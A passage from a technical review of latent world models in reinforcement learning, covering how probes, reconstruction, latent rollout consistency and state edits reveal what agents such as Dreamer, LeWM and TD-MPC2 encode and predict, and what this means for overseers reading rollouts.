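Reconstruction can also neglect small objects, like the ball in Breakout. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested this by shrinking the important objects in five control tasks. In one, an arm with two joints has to reach a target a third of its usual size. Their decoder-free variant of Dreamer did substantially better on these tasks than DreamerV3. They also covered parts of the image to see which ones the policy responded to. Their agent's policy responded sharply to the target, while the other agents' responses were more diffuse.

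Decoded images can also be inconsistent over time. Bredis and colleagues trained decoders on the frozen latent states of several agents. In Dreamer's decoded frames, the object that mattered for the task would appear and then fade, although the scene had not changed. The object persisted in frames decoded from their own agent, NE-Dreamer. This comparison is based on example images, without measurements.

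### How to probe a recurrent world model

A probe can test for information that no image shows, but the researcher must first choose which vector to probe. In Dreamer, only the stochastic part $z_t$ depends directly on the current image, so a probe on the deterministic part $h_t$ alone tests for information retained from earlier steps or predicted from them. A probe on both parts can also use information from the current image, so a study of memory needs a baseline that measures how much can be predicted from that image alone.

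Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner (2022) probed the world model of DreamerV2 in *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes*. Their environment, Memory Maze, generates a new maze for each episode and places coloured objects in it. The agent sees the maze in first person and has to keep returning to whichever object is the current target. For the probes, the researchers used a scripted program to record 30,000 walks of 1,000 steps in mazes of 9×9 tiles with three objects, and another 30,000 in mazes of 15×15 tiles with six.

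They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the world model on 29,000 of the walks, using images and actions but no map.
2. They froze it and trained one probe to predict which tiles are walls, and another to predict where each object is relative to the agent.
3. They tested the probes on the remaining 1,000 walks, counting only the second half of each, because a model cannot know rooms that the agent has not yet visited.

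The probes take both parts of the latent state as input, plus the agent's true position and heading. The wall probe needs the position and heading because the map uses fixed coordinates, which the agent can't work out from its own view. The probe also needs to be nonlinear. Suppose the latent state encodes a wall two tiles ahead of an agent at (4, 4). If the agent faces north, the wall is at (4, 6), and if it faces east, the wall is at (6, 4). A linear probe can't represent this because it can only add separate contributions from the latent state and the heading. Linear probes did poorly, and accuracy rose as hidden layers were added, up to four.

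A probe this powerful might reconstruct the map from raw traces of past images, even if the world model had not organised them usefully. To check, Pasukonis and colleagues trained the same probe on a world model with random weights. The probe did only slightly better than a constant guess, so the good results on trained models depend on what those models learned.

### Walls and objects out of view

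The table compares Dreamer's world model with three reference points. The constant guess is the average over the training data. The image-only probe reads an encoding of the current view and has no memory. The third is a similar recurrent network that learned from the true answers, because the probe's gradients trained the whole network.

| What the probe reads | Walls correct, 9×9 | Walls correct, 15×15 | Squared error for objects, 9×9 | Squared error for objects, 15×15 |
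|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (constant guess) | 80.8% | 78.3% | 23.9 | 64.8 |
| Current image only | 84.1% | 78.7% | 17.2 | 56.2 |
| Dreamer's world model | 89.0% | 80.0% | 8.3 | 39.5 |
| The same, with memory carried over in training | 94.0% | 80.5% | 6.2 | 33.8 |
| Network trained on the answers | 99.7% | 88.5% | 0.3 | 9.2 |

The constant guess gets about 80% of the tiles right because most tiles are the same in every maze. The best Dreamer model closes 69% of the gap between that guess and a perfect map in small mazes, but only 10% in large ones. It remembers objects better, with squared error 74% lower than the constant guess's in small mazes and 48% lower in large ones.

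"Memory carried over" means that the latent state was passed from one training sequence to the next. Dreamer normally starts each 48-step sequence with an empty memory, so remembering anything for longer never lowers the loss. When Pasukonis and colleagues carried the state over, wall accuracy in small mazes rose from 89% to 94%. The same limit on memory applied to the broken vase once the robot had left the room.

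Even the network trained on the answers got only 88.5% of the walls right in large mazes, so the training objective is not the only limit. Networks of this kind may not be able to store that much information reliably.

The agents' performance followed the same pattern. With memory carried over, Dreamer found 33.2 objects per episode in 9×9 mazes, more than a human player's 26.4. In 15×15 mazes it found 5.6, compared with 67.7 for the human.

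### LeWM encodes positions better than rotations

LeWM is trained without rewards or reconstruction, so probing it shows how much a model learns just from predicting its own next latent state. Maes and colleagues probed it on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane, and on OGBench-Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. For comparison, they also probed DINO-WM, whose encoder is a frozen image model pretrained on about 124 million images. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true values, where 1 is perfect.

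| Variable | LeWM, linear probe | LeWM, nonlinear probe | DINO-WM, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of T-shaped block | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Angle of T-shaped block | 0.902 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Position of cube | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Position of robot's hand | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Horizontal rotation of robot's hand | 0.124 | 0.213 | 0.917 |
| Horizontal rotation of cube | 0.062 | 0.164 | 0.304 |
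| Speed of arm's joints | 0.095 | 0.386 | 0.852 |

LeWM's latent state encodes positions almost perfectly, but the probes recover hardly anything about the cube's orientation. The correlation for orientation is 0.164, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance.

DINO-WM's probe recovers the rotation of the robot's hand from the same images, so the information is there and LeWM's encoder either drops it or stores it in a form that the probe cannot read. LeWM also has much less room to store such details, since DINO-WM uses about 200 times as many vectors per image. Both models do badly on the cube's rotation, so the cause there is less clear. If the cube's faces look alike, a quarter turn produces an identical image, and no encoder could recover the full rotation. The T-shaped block has no such symmetry, and LeWM does encode its angle.

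The encoders in LeWM and DINO-WM process one image at a time, so they cannot measure speed directly. This suggests that the arm's pose partly predicts its speed in these recordings.

Decoded images are consistent with the probe results. Maes and colleagues trained a decoder on LeWM's latent states and used it to view rollouts. The decoded images showed the overall scene and the cube's movement correctly, but lost the orientation of the robot's hand at longer horizons. When they added a reconstruction loss to LeWM's training, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%. They suggest that this loss makes the model encode visual details that don't help with control.

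### Dreamer without reconstruction

Several variants of Dreamer also do without a reconstruction loss. *MuDreamer* (2024) trains the latent state by predicting values and past actions, in addition to the usual reward and continuation. It keeps a decoder but blocks its gradients. The 2026 variants instead tie the latent state to the output of the image encoder. R2-Dreamer matches each latent state with the current image's encoding, while Dreamer-CDP and NE-Dreamer predict the next image's encoding.

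*Dreamer-CDP* compares some of these signals in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements. Dreamer-CDP scored 16.2% and DreamerV3 14.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, while MuDreamer scored 7.3%. With neither reconstruction nor the new prediction loss, the score was only 3.2%. Blocking the reward signal from Dreamer-CDP's latent states lowered the score much less, to 12.7%. The latent state evidently needs a strong link to the observations, but reconstructing pixels isn't the only way to provide it. Dreamer-CDP earned less total reward than DreamerV3, however, 9.8 compared with 11.7.

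The disadvantage of giving up reconstruction may only appear when the task changes. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore without task reward, then trained policies for new tasks inside the resulting world models. They compared DreamerV3, NE-Dreamer and R2-Dreamer under 24 exploration strategies. Reconstruction generally worked best when the agent learned from images. When the agent sensed its joints directly, R2-Dreamer could also transfer well to related tasks.

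Like these agents, an overseer may need information from the latent state that nobody had in mind during training. The results suggest that reconstruction makes such information more likely to be there. Probes for specific variables would test this more directly than task scores do.

### Looking for symbols and sparse features

The stochastic part of DreamerV3's latent state is discrete. In a standard configuration, it consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. But training does not label these values, and nothing makes a single variable stand for a single concept such as "tree".

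In the undated manuscript *Distilling Symbols from Perceptual World Models*, Saldyt and Zand looked for such concepts in a DreamerV3 model trained on Crafter by correlating each element of the deterministic part $h$ with the kinds of tile in the scene, such as grass, wood and rock. The model encoded these materials, but each one was spread over many elements. They then added a sparse code to the model, with a penalty that pushes most of the code's elements towards zero. This concentrated materials into single variables, and the agent's reward fell slightly. The evidence consists only of correlation plots.

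*LpWM* (2026) builds sparsity into a model similar to LeWM. Its latent states have no negative elements, and most elements are zero. Sparse states are meant to make the dynamics simpler. Suppose a ball can be in 1,000 different situations and each has its own element, which is 1 in that situation and 0 otherwise. Then predicting the next situation is a matrix multiplication, however complicated the ball's movement is. *LpWM* relaxes this scheme by letting several elements be nonzero at once.

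In the trained model, which elements were active indicated the discrete regime of the dynamics, and the sizes of those elements gave the continuous state within that regime. One regime could be the agent touching the block. With medium-sized prediction networks, *LpWM* also had a success rate on Push-T up to 57% higher than LeWM's. So sparse features need not reduce performance, although nobody has yet shown this for Dreamer itself.

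### Adding the probe to the training loss

Instead of hoping that a variable is readable, designers can train the model to make it readable. Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, tried this on a game based on Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The model observes only the distance to the nearest obstacle in 180 directions. A recurrent network predicts the next observation in compressed form, with the loss

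$$L=L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{k,t}\big(W_k r_t-f_{k,t}\big)^2.$$

Here $r_t$ is the network's hidden state, $f_{k,t}$ is the true value of variable $k$ (the bird's height, vertical speed or angle), and $W_k$ contains the weights of a linear probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one sends its gradients back into the network.

Zahorodnii compared $\lambda=64$ with $\lambda=0$, which is ordinary training. As expected, the three variables in the loss became easier to decode with $\lambda=64$. More surprisingly, so did variables that were not in the loss, which a linear probe decoded no better after ordinary training than from an untrained network. The model's predictions of new episodes also improved, about as much as they did when the network's size was doubled.

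The probe loss made the hidden state more readable, but its effect on rollouts was mixed. Errors grew more slowly while the bird flew from one pair of pipes to the next, but not while it passed through a pair.

Pasukonis and colleagues tried a similar change in Memory Maze, using the loss from the probe for object positions to help train Dreamer's world model. The number of objects found per episode rose from 31.4 to 44.5 in 11×11 mazes and from 5.6 to 14.7 in 15×15 mazes. Poor memory for objects had evidently been limiting the agent's performance.

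A probe loss could also make a model represent something that the reward ignores, such as the vase, if the training data include labels for it. Someone must think of the variable in advance, although Zahorodnii's results suggest that other variables may become more readable too. As with the MuZero agents trained with a decoder, a good probe result after such training is little evidence about agents trained without the extra loss.

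### Equal probe scores, unequal planning

For an agent to plan well, its latent states have to contain the right information in a form that its planner can use. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, show how far these two requirements can come apart. They trained LeWM and three variants of it on Push-T for one pass through the data:

- "Inverse-only" also has to infer each action from the latent states before and after it.
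- DA-LeWM has the same extra task, and also has to predict a demonstrator's next actions from the current latent state and that of the goal.
- "All-heads" adds reward and value predictions to DA-LeWM's two tasks, but with faulty targets.

The extra networks play no part in planning. All four models plan as LeWM does, by minimising the latent distance to the goal.

| Model | Linear probe for the true state, $R^2$ | Agreement between latent and real ranking of plans | Success rate |
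|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.41 | 92.7% |

Probes for actions gave similarly close results, and no probe score differed by more than 0.03 between the four models. Probes clearly distinguished a fifth model, which Wang and colleagues trained without LeWM's protection against collapse. On that model, the probe for the true state had an $R^2$ of −6.14, far worse than guessing the average, and the model succeeded in 2% of episodes.

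Two models can have equal probe scores but plan unequally well, because a probe can rescale the latent state, whereas the planner uses latent distances without rescaling them. Suppose the true state has two coordinates and the goal is (0, 0). Plan A ends at (1, 2), which is 2.24 from the goal, and plan B ends at (3, 0), which is 3 away, so A is better. If the encoder stores the second coordinate at three times its size, plan A's latent state is (1, 6), at a distance of 6.08, and plan B's is still (3, 0), at a distance of 3, so the planner picks B. A linear probe can still recover the true state perfectly by dividing the second coordinate by three.

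Wang and colleagues turn this into a condition for correct rankings. Let $c_{\text{real}}$ be a plan's true distance from the goal and $c_{\text{lat}}$ its distance in latent space. If the encoder multiplies distances by at least $\mu$ and at most $L$, and the last unrolled state is at most $\epsilon$ away from the correct encoded state, then

$$\mu\,c_{\text{real}}-\epsilon\ \le\ c_{\text{lat}}\ \le\ L\,c_{\text{real}}+\epsilon.$$

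The planner is certain to prefer the better of two plans if $\mu d_w > L d_b + 2\epsilon$, where $d_w$ and $d_b$ are the real distances from the goal at which the worse and better plans end. In the example, $\mu=1$, $L=3$ and $\epsilon=0$, so the worse plan must end more than three times as far from the goal. Probe scores can also mislead because the planner's choice depends on the rollout error $\epsilon$, which probes on encoded states don't measure.

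To measure rankings directly, the researchers drew 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs, ran them in both the model and the simulator, and computed the rank correlation between the model's distances and the simulator's. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Adding the task of inferring actions raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.42, plausibly because the latent state then has to change in a way that reveals the action.

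However, rankings explain only part of the differences in success. Inverse-only and DA-LeWM rank random plans about equally well, yet their success rates differ by 29 percentage points. The correlation among the 30 best plans at the end of the search was close to zero for every model, so the correlation there doesn't explain the difference either.

The size of the gap also depends on how long the models train. Wang and colleagues trained each of the four models only once and briefly. After ten passes through the data, DA-LeWM succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, while LeWM's published result is 96%. LeWM's latent state was thus readable well before it was good for planning.

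Fully trained models can show a similar mismatch. In TwoRoom, a simple navigation task, linear probes recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.996 from LeWM and 0.824 from DINO-WM. Yet DINO-WM reached its goal in 100% of episodes and LeWM in 87%. Maes and colleagues suggest that LeWM's dynamics or the planning procedure may be at fault, since LeWM's encoded states contain the necessary information.

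The scaling problem mainly affects planners that measure success by latent distance. Dreamer's actor is a trained network, so it can learn to rescale its input much as a probe does, although it may still not use information that a probe recovers.

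## Does a high score show that the imagined dynamics are accurate?

A high score does not show that an agent's rollouts are accurate. The clearest evidence comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, who trained three kinds of world model on tasks simple enough to compare every prediction with the true physics. With images as input, two of the three earned high rewards even though their rollouts soon departed from what happened. A study of Atari agents similarly found that they played well despite weak models.

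### Two conditions for a faithful model

Let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in environment state $s$. Let $e(s)$ be the encoded state that the agent computes in $s$, and let $\hat F$ be its dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. **Predicting matches acting and then encoding.** For every state and action, $\hat F(e(s),a)=e(F(s,a))$.
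2. **Distinct environment states get distinct latent states.** If $s\neq s'$, then $e(s)\neq e(s')$.

A model that maps every observation to the same vector meets the first condition perfectly but fails the second. A model with a perfect encoder and random predictions does the opposite. In the vase example, a latent state that contains only the robot's location meets the first condition but fails the second, because it is the same whether the vase is broken or intact.

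A value-equivalent model can therefore be unfaithful to the environment and still support good control. Hansen and colleagues designed TD-MPC2 to predict the returns of action sequences, and argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. But faithfulness matters to anyone reading a rollout as a forecast of the environment.

### Latent rollout consistency

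To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode, unroll the model along the recorded actions, and compare the result with the encoded state for the same moment. Their score is latent rollout consistency (LRC). For a rollout of $H$ steps, with $i$ numbering the episodes, it is

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert z_{H,i}^0-z_{0,i}^H\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert z_{H,i}^0-\bar z_H^0\rVert^2}.$$

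Here $z_{H,i}^0$ is the encoded state at step $H$, $z_{0,i}^H$ is the unrolled state, and $\bar z_H^0$ is the average encoded state over all episodes. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. For example, suppose the latent state is a single number, with encoded values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four episodes and predictions of 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 4.5. The squared errors add up to 0.75, and the squared distances of the encoded values from their average add up to 5, so LRC is 1 − 0.75/5 = 85%.

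A collapsed model can get a high LRC because its latent states are easy to predict, so the researchers pair LRC with probes for the second condition. LRC also detects errors in the dynamics that probes miss. In the cart-and-pole simulation with noisy dynamics, LRC and reward both fell while probe accuracy stayed perfect. That simulation contained no learned model. The planner used the true simulator to evaluate 50 random action sequences at each decision, and the researchers corrupted one part of the system at a time.

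With exact dynamics and noise added to the encoder instead, LRC collapsed because small errors in the starting state grow during a rollout. The probes still did well, and the reward could stay high because the planner gets a new observation before each decision. A low LRC can therefore result from errors in either the encoder or the dynamics model, and it doesn't always mean a low reward.

LRC also depends on how a model arranges its latent space. As a check, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used probes to decode the unrolled states and compared them with the true physical states. The accuracy of these decoded rollouts correlated with LRC at 0.81 across models and environments. Most models trained on images looked less inaccurate by this measure than by LRC, but the models ranked in the same order.

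### Three world models on three simple tasks

The main experiment compared DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright. In CartPole, it does this by moving a cart, a harder task than the balancing version used with MuZero. In Reacher, it brings the tip of a two-part arm to a target. The researchers trained separate models on images and on state vectors, which list the true positions and velocities. They ran training four times for each combination of method, task and input type, producing 72 models.

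All the models were tested on the same 1,000 episodes of 100 steps per task, recorded with random actions that covered a wide range of states. Rollouts from image-trained models lost accuracy faster than those from state-trained models, falling close to the level of a baseline that assumes nothing changes after the first step.

The probe results suggest one reason. Each probe's error was expressed as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled targets. These errors were 0–7% for positions in most conditions and 3–22% for velocities. Velocity errors were much higher for the image-trained models than for the state-trained ones. The CartPole results were as follows.

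| Model | LRC at 10 steps, from state vectors | LRC at 10 steps, from images | Velocity error, from state vectors | Velocity error, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| LeWM | 100.0% | 96.7% | 0.7% | 10.2% |

Ranking the image-trained models by reward would put the least accurate rollouts ahead of the most accurate ones. The image-trained TD-MPC2 agents had the lowest LRC in the table, 29.6%, but still earned a high reward. LeWM had an LRC of 96.7% from images but a reward of only 151 out of a maximum of about 1,000, compared with 757 from state vectors.

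LeWM has no trained policy and relies entirely on a planner, so its low reward does not prove that its model is bad. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) classifies a failure in such a system as a search error if another planner would have succeeded with the same model, cost function and computing budget, and as a model error otherwise.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider state in their abstract that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment's dynamics. Their results for state vectors are less negative. LeWM's LRC on CartPole was still 99.9% after 30 steps, its velocity error was below 1%, and it earned a fairly high reward. LRC after 30 steps was 81.9% for DreamerV3 and 83.4% for TD-MPC2. The strongest evidence of a gap between reward and accuracy on CartPole comes from models that learned from images.

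The researchers also examined a published TD-MPC2 model to see whether the gap extends beyond three small tasks. The model has 317 million parameters and was trained on 30 control tasks with 11 kinds of simulated body. A task's reward did not correlate with its LRC at 30 steps ($\rho=-0.11$, $p=0.56$). On several tasks, including most of those with a walking robot, the model earned nearly the maximum reward with an LRC close to zero. The model receives state vectors, so difficulty interpreting images cannot explain the result. LRC was generally lower for tasks with more state variables ($\rho=-0.53$).

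### Planning without the value and policy networks

TD-MPC2 can succeed with inaccurate long rollouts because it only looks three steps ahead. Its planner scores a sequence of actions by

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\gamma^kR(z^k,a_k)+\gamma^3Q(z^3,a_3),$$

where $R$ predicts the reward of each step and $Q$ predicts everything that comes after. The policy network also suggests some of the sequences.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how much the dynamics model could do alone. They froze it, stopped using the reward, value and policy networks, and planned as follows:

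1. The planner samples action sequences and unrolls the dynamics model along each of them.
2. A probe translates every unrolled state into physical variables, such as the angle of the pole.
3. The planner adds up the squared distances from these variables to the goal, for example an upright pole, and searches for the sequence with the lowest total.
4. The agent takes the first action of that sequence and plans again from the next observation.

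On Pendulum and CartPole, planning up to ten steps ahead earned little more reward than random actions. At 20 to 50 steps, the state-trained models matched the full agent's reward of about 900, while the image-trained models reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning one step ahead was enough to earn about 950 with either kind of input.

The full agent thus depends on its value network to identify movements that will eventually help swing up the pole. An image-trained agent's dynamics model isn't accurate enough for a longer rollout to replace the value network. Some of the shortfall may come from the probe, which could decode unrolled states inaccurately, but the success of the state-trained models shows that the planning method can work.

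### Why do images make prediction harder?

A model trained on images has to infer velocity from several of them. To test whether this was the problem, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained new CartPole models that received the true velocities along with each image. The models received no velocities during a rollout, so they still had to predict how the velocities would change.

This raised TD-MPC2's LRC at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% and LeWM's from 96.7% to 99.6%, but lowered DreamerV3's from 63.8% to 37.9%. The researchers suggest that DreamerV3 got worse because the velocity was available to its posterior but not its prior, so the two may no longer have matched.

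Better velocities did not solve the problem of long rollouts. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities had an LRC of 79.5% after ten steps but only 5.0% after 30. Better velocities also did not reliably improve the score. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, LeWM's rose only from 151 to 178, and DreamerV3's fell.

The velocity experiment also shows why LRC should be used with a probe. LeWM models that received a single image without velocities had a velocity error of about 130%, worse than the control probe, but their LRC at ten steps was 79.4%. Their latent states were fairly predictable even though they contained almost no usable information about velocity.

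In another experiment, the researchers left out images and scrambled CartPole's state vector with up to three layers of an invertible nonlinear function. The scrambling loses no information, so any failure must come from how the model learns to use that information. LeWM's LRC and reward both fell with more layers. It solved the task with zero or one layer, but not with two or three.

Small errors in the encoded position accompanied this change. The probe's error was about 0.5% with one layer, where LeWM succeeded, and above 1.5% with two, where it failed. The image-trained model also failed, with an error slightly above 1%. A position error of 1% would be an excellent probe result, but it may already be too large for a planner that depends on long rollouts.

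### Does a low LRC always matter?

The three main tasks are small and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples, not as proof that all latent world models fail in this way. The simplicity of the tasks makes the failures more informative, because a model that cannot predict a cart and pole will probably predict a more complicated machine poorly too. But the tasks cannot show how often the problem occurs elsewhere.

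Random actions may lead to states the agents never encounter in normal use, so the researchers repeated the analysis on episodes that each agent generated itself. With one exception, LRC was the same or lower. Scores could be lower partly because LRC divides the error by how much the encoded states vary. If an angle has a standard deviation of 50 degrees across episodes, a typical error of 5 degrees gives an LRC of 99%. If a skilled agent keeps the standard deviation down to 5 degrees, the same error gives 0%. This effect cannot explain the low scores on random actions, which produce a wide range of states.

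Dreamer also doesn't need a 30-step forecast to choose an action, because a new observation can correct its latent state at every step. Its training rollouts last at most 16 steps, so a 30-step LRC is a stricter test than its normal use. The ten-step result, however, is within the range that its training depends on.

Because Dreamer samples its stochastic part at random, a rollout may be valid without matching the recorded future. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduced this problem by averaging 500 sampled rollouts from the same starting state. A deterministic environment has only one correct future, so a well-informed model should predict it. In a random environment, even a perfect model can have a low LRC. For example, if a coin toss leads to a latent state of −1 or +1, a perfect model's average prediction is 0, which gives an LRC of 0%. A fair score for such environments would have to compare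 whole distributions.

LRC is also a poor fit for MuZero because it would count all drift between unrolled and encoded states as error, even when the predicted values stay similar. A probe fitted to the unrolled states would be a fairer test.

Finally, as with MuZero's biased values, an error that is the same for every action may not change the planner's choice. Suppose three actions would move a block by 1, 2 and 3 cm. Predictions of 6, 7 and 8 cm are all 5 cm too high but still rank the actions correctly by distance, whereas predictions of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 cm have much smaller errors but reverse the ranking.

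In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these two kinds of error in four families of world model, including DreamerV3, on four tasks. They tried 300 action sequences from each starting state, restoring the simulator to that state before each one. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task, the error common to all 300 predictions was larger than the error in the differences between them. But in six of those 14, including two with DreamerV3, correcting only the differences improved the choice of actions more than correcting only the common error. In a separate experiment with LeWM, correcting the common error was better on two tasks, so neither kind can safely be ignored.

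Training a model to predict its latent states more accurately can make an agent worse. In *VPFlow* (2026), a planner trained to predict values succeeded in 78.4% of attempts on one set of manipulation tasks. A version trained to match encoded states had a much smaller prediction error but succeeded in only 28.0%. On another task, both the prediction error and the success rate fell almost to zero because the encoder had collapsed.

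### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested world models by using them in place of the game. They reproduced five agents, each with about 100,000 steps of real experience. DreamerV3, TWISTER and STORM predict latent states, DIAMOND generates images, and Simulus predicts image tokens. They then froze each agent's world model, trained a new policy from scratch inside it, and tested that policy in real Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21.

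They also trained the original kind of agent for 50% longer than usual, either updating the world model throughout or freezing it at the end of the normal training period. The two right-hand columns show the final scores.

| Agent | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model | Longer training, model updated | Longer training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
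| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies did much worse than the original agents. The new policies also scored lower in most of the 26 games of the Atari100K benchmark: 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this comparison because of the amount of computation it required.

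One proposed explanation is that the world model mainly generates useful practice near situations the agent has recently experienced. The agent then collects new data, which corrects the model where the policy has begun to exploit its errors. DreamerV3 fits this explanation well because its score fell to the minimum when training continued with a frozen model. DIAMOND and TWISTER also did worse with frozen models. Simulus did not, and STORM's result depended on when its model was frozen, so the lack of updates can explain only part of the gap.

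Training a new policy is a severe test because an untrained policy acts differently from the original agent, and later it can learn to exploit any remaining error in a model that never changes. A low score shows that the model is a poor substitute for the game, but not that it mispredicts the original agent's usual behaviour. The results also come from a single training run per agent, and the reproduced DreamerV3 was not strong at Pong to begin with.

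The researchers also looked at the rollouts directly. These looked consistent when the agents' original policies chose the actions, but the errors became obvious when a separate policy trained in the real game chose them. The ball vanished in DreamerV3's rollout and reversed direction for no reason in Simulus's. The player's paddle vanished in DIAMOND's, and STORM's model failed to respond properly to actions.

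Small objects were part of the problem, as in MuZero's decoded games. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on recorded play with an extra loss for reconstructing the ball's pixels. For DreamerV3, this raised the average score of new policies from −19.2 to −13.4. In the published example, the ball stayed visible and bounced off the paddle. Policies trained in the DIAMOND, TWISTER and Simulus models also improved, but all remained far from a perfect score.

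A change in the environment can also expose errors. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, tested a DreamerV3 agent trained to make a simulated robot walk. On slippery ground, its reward dropped from about 650 to 200. They also measured how the robot's motion departed from constant velocity. This measure changed with friction in the simulator, but did not change detectably in the agent's imagined motion.

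The researchers conclude that the model continues familiar motion without representing the forces behind it. But the model may instead have had too little evidence that the ground was slippery, because each rollout started from five observations, which covered less than one cycle of the robot's gait.

### Reading intentions from imagined futures

An overseer could use a rollout to predict what will happen to the environment, or to learn what the agent is trying to bring about. These uses need separate tests. Suppose a robot's planner chooses to push a box because its model predicts that the box will land on a shelf, but the box falls to the floor. The rollout is a bad forecast, yet it correctly shows why the robot pushed the box. LRC measures the accuracy of the forecast. To test whether rollouts reveal intentions, researchers can check how well the rollouts predict the agent's later actions,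 as Chung and colleagues did with their modified MuZero in Sokoban.

Even an accurate rollout may stop too early to show the goal. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead on CartPole, while planning without its value network had to look at least 20 steps ahead to swing up the pole. Someone who decoded the rollouts behind the agent's first few actions would see the cart and pole move slightly, not a balanced pole. The agent chooses those actions because of the value the network gives to the last state, and no one can tell from that single number which outcome it stands for.

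A Dreamer rollout generated at decision time doesn't explain why the agent chose its action, but it may still be a reasonable forecast if the world model is accurate for the current situation and policy. A realistic-looking video is weak evidence that the model is accurate. The Pong rollouts looked consistent under the agents' own policies but failed under a different policy. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dreamer-type rollouts can also drift towards familiar states.

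An overseer can at least measure how far ahead the forecasts are useful. After an agent has acted, the overseer can compute LRC at every horizon from the real observations and actions in the agent's log, without labels for physical variables. Where such labels exist, probes can show which variables the rollout predicts correctly. If the predicted position of a robot's arm is accurate for ten steps but its speed for only three, there is little reason to trust a collision predicted at step eight. These tests cover only the actions in the log, so a forecast for a different action needs its own test.

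## Does editing a latent state change what the model predicts?

Editing a latent state can change what a world model predicts. In a small recurrent model of two moving objects, a single edit to one object's velocity redirected the next 12 predicted steps roughly as intended. In DreamerV3, similar edits have so far had small and inconsistent effects.

### Decodable and used information

A linear probe predicts a variable $f$ from a latent state $z$ as $w^\top z+b$. Training fits $w$ only to predict $f$, regardless of how the model's own networks use $z$. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that removing features only the probe relied on changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the behaviour substantially more often than removing the same number of random features.

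Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way in which an accurate probe can point in the wrong direction. If the elements of the latent state are uncorrelated with one another, the probe gives element $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(z_i,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z_i)+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights, known as ridge regularisation. Without the penalty, an element that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny covariance.

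Suppose $f$ has a variance of 1 and the model uses only element 1, which has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with $f$. The model ignores element 2, which has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with $f$. Without a penalty, the probe's weights are 0.8 and 10, so it points almost entirely along element 2, even though that element raises the share of variance explained only from 64% to 65%. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 changes element 1 by just 0.008, whereas a real increase of 1 in $f$ goes with an average increase of 0.8 in element 1. The model would barely respond to the edit. With $\lambda/n=0.1$, the weights are 0.73 and 0.01, and the edit changes element 1 by 1.37, which is too much but in the right direction.

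Emneby and colleagues found this problem in a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process. A probe without a penalty was the most accurate, but edits along its directions left the transformer's output with a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.002 for a ridge probe. When they edited people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, the unpenalised probe was no better than making no edit, while a ridge probe roughly halved the error. Too strong a penalty also made the edits worse, so they recommend choosing its strength by how well the edits work instead of how well the probe predicts.

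### How to test a state edit

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, treats decodability and "steerability" as separate claims. Testing the second claim in a world model takes several steps:

1. **Find a direction.** This can be the weight vector of a linear probe, or a typical difference between latent states that differ only in the variable of interest.
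2. **Shift the latent state once.** The smallest shift that changes a probe's reading by $\delta$ is $z'=z+\delta\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$.
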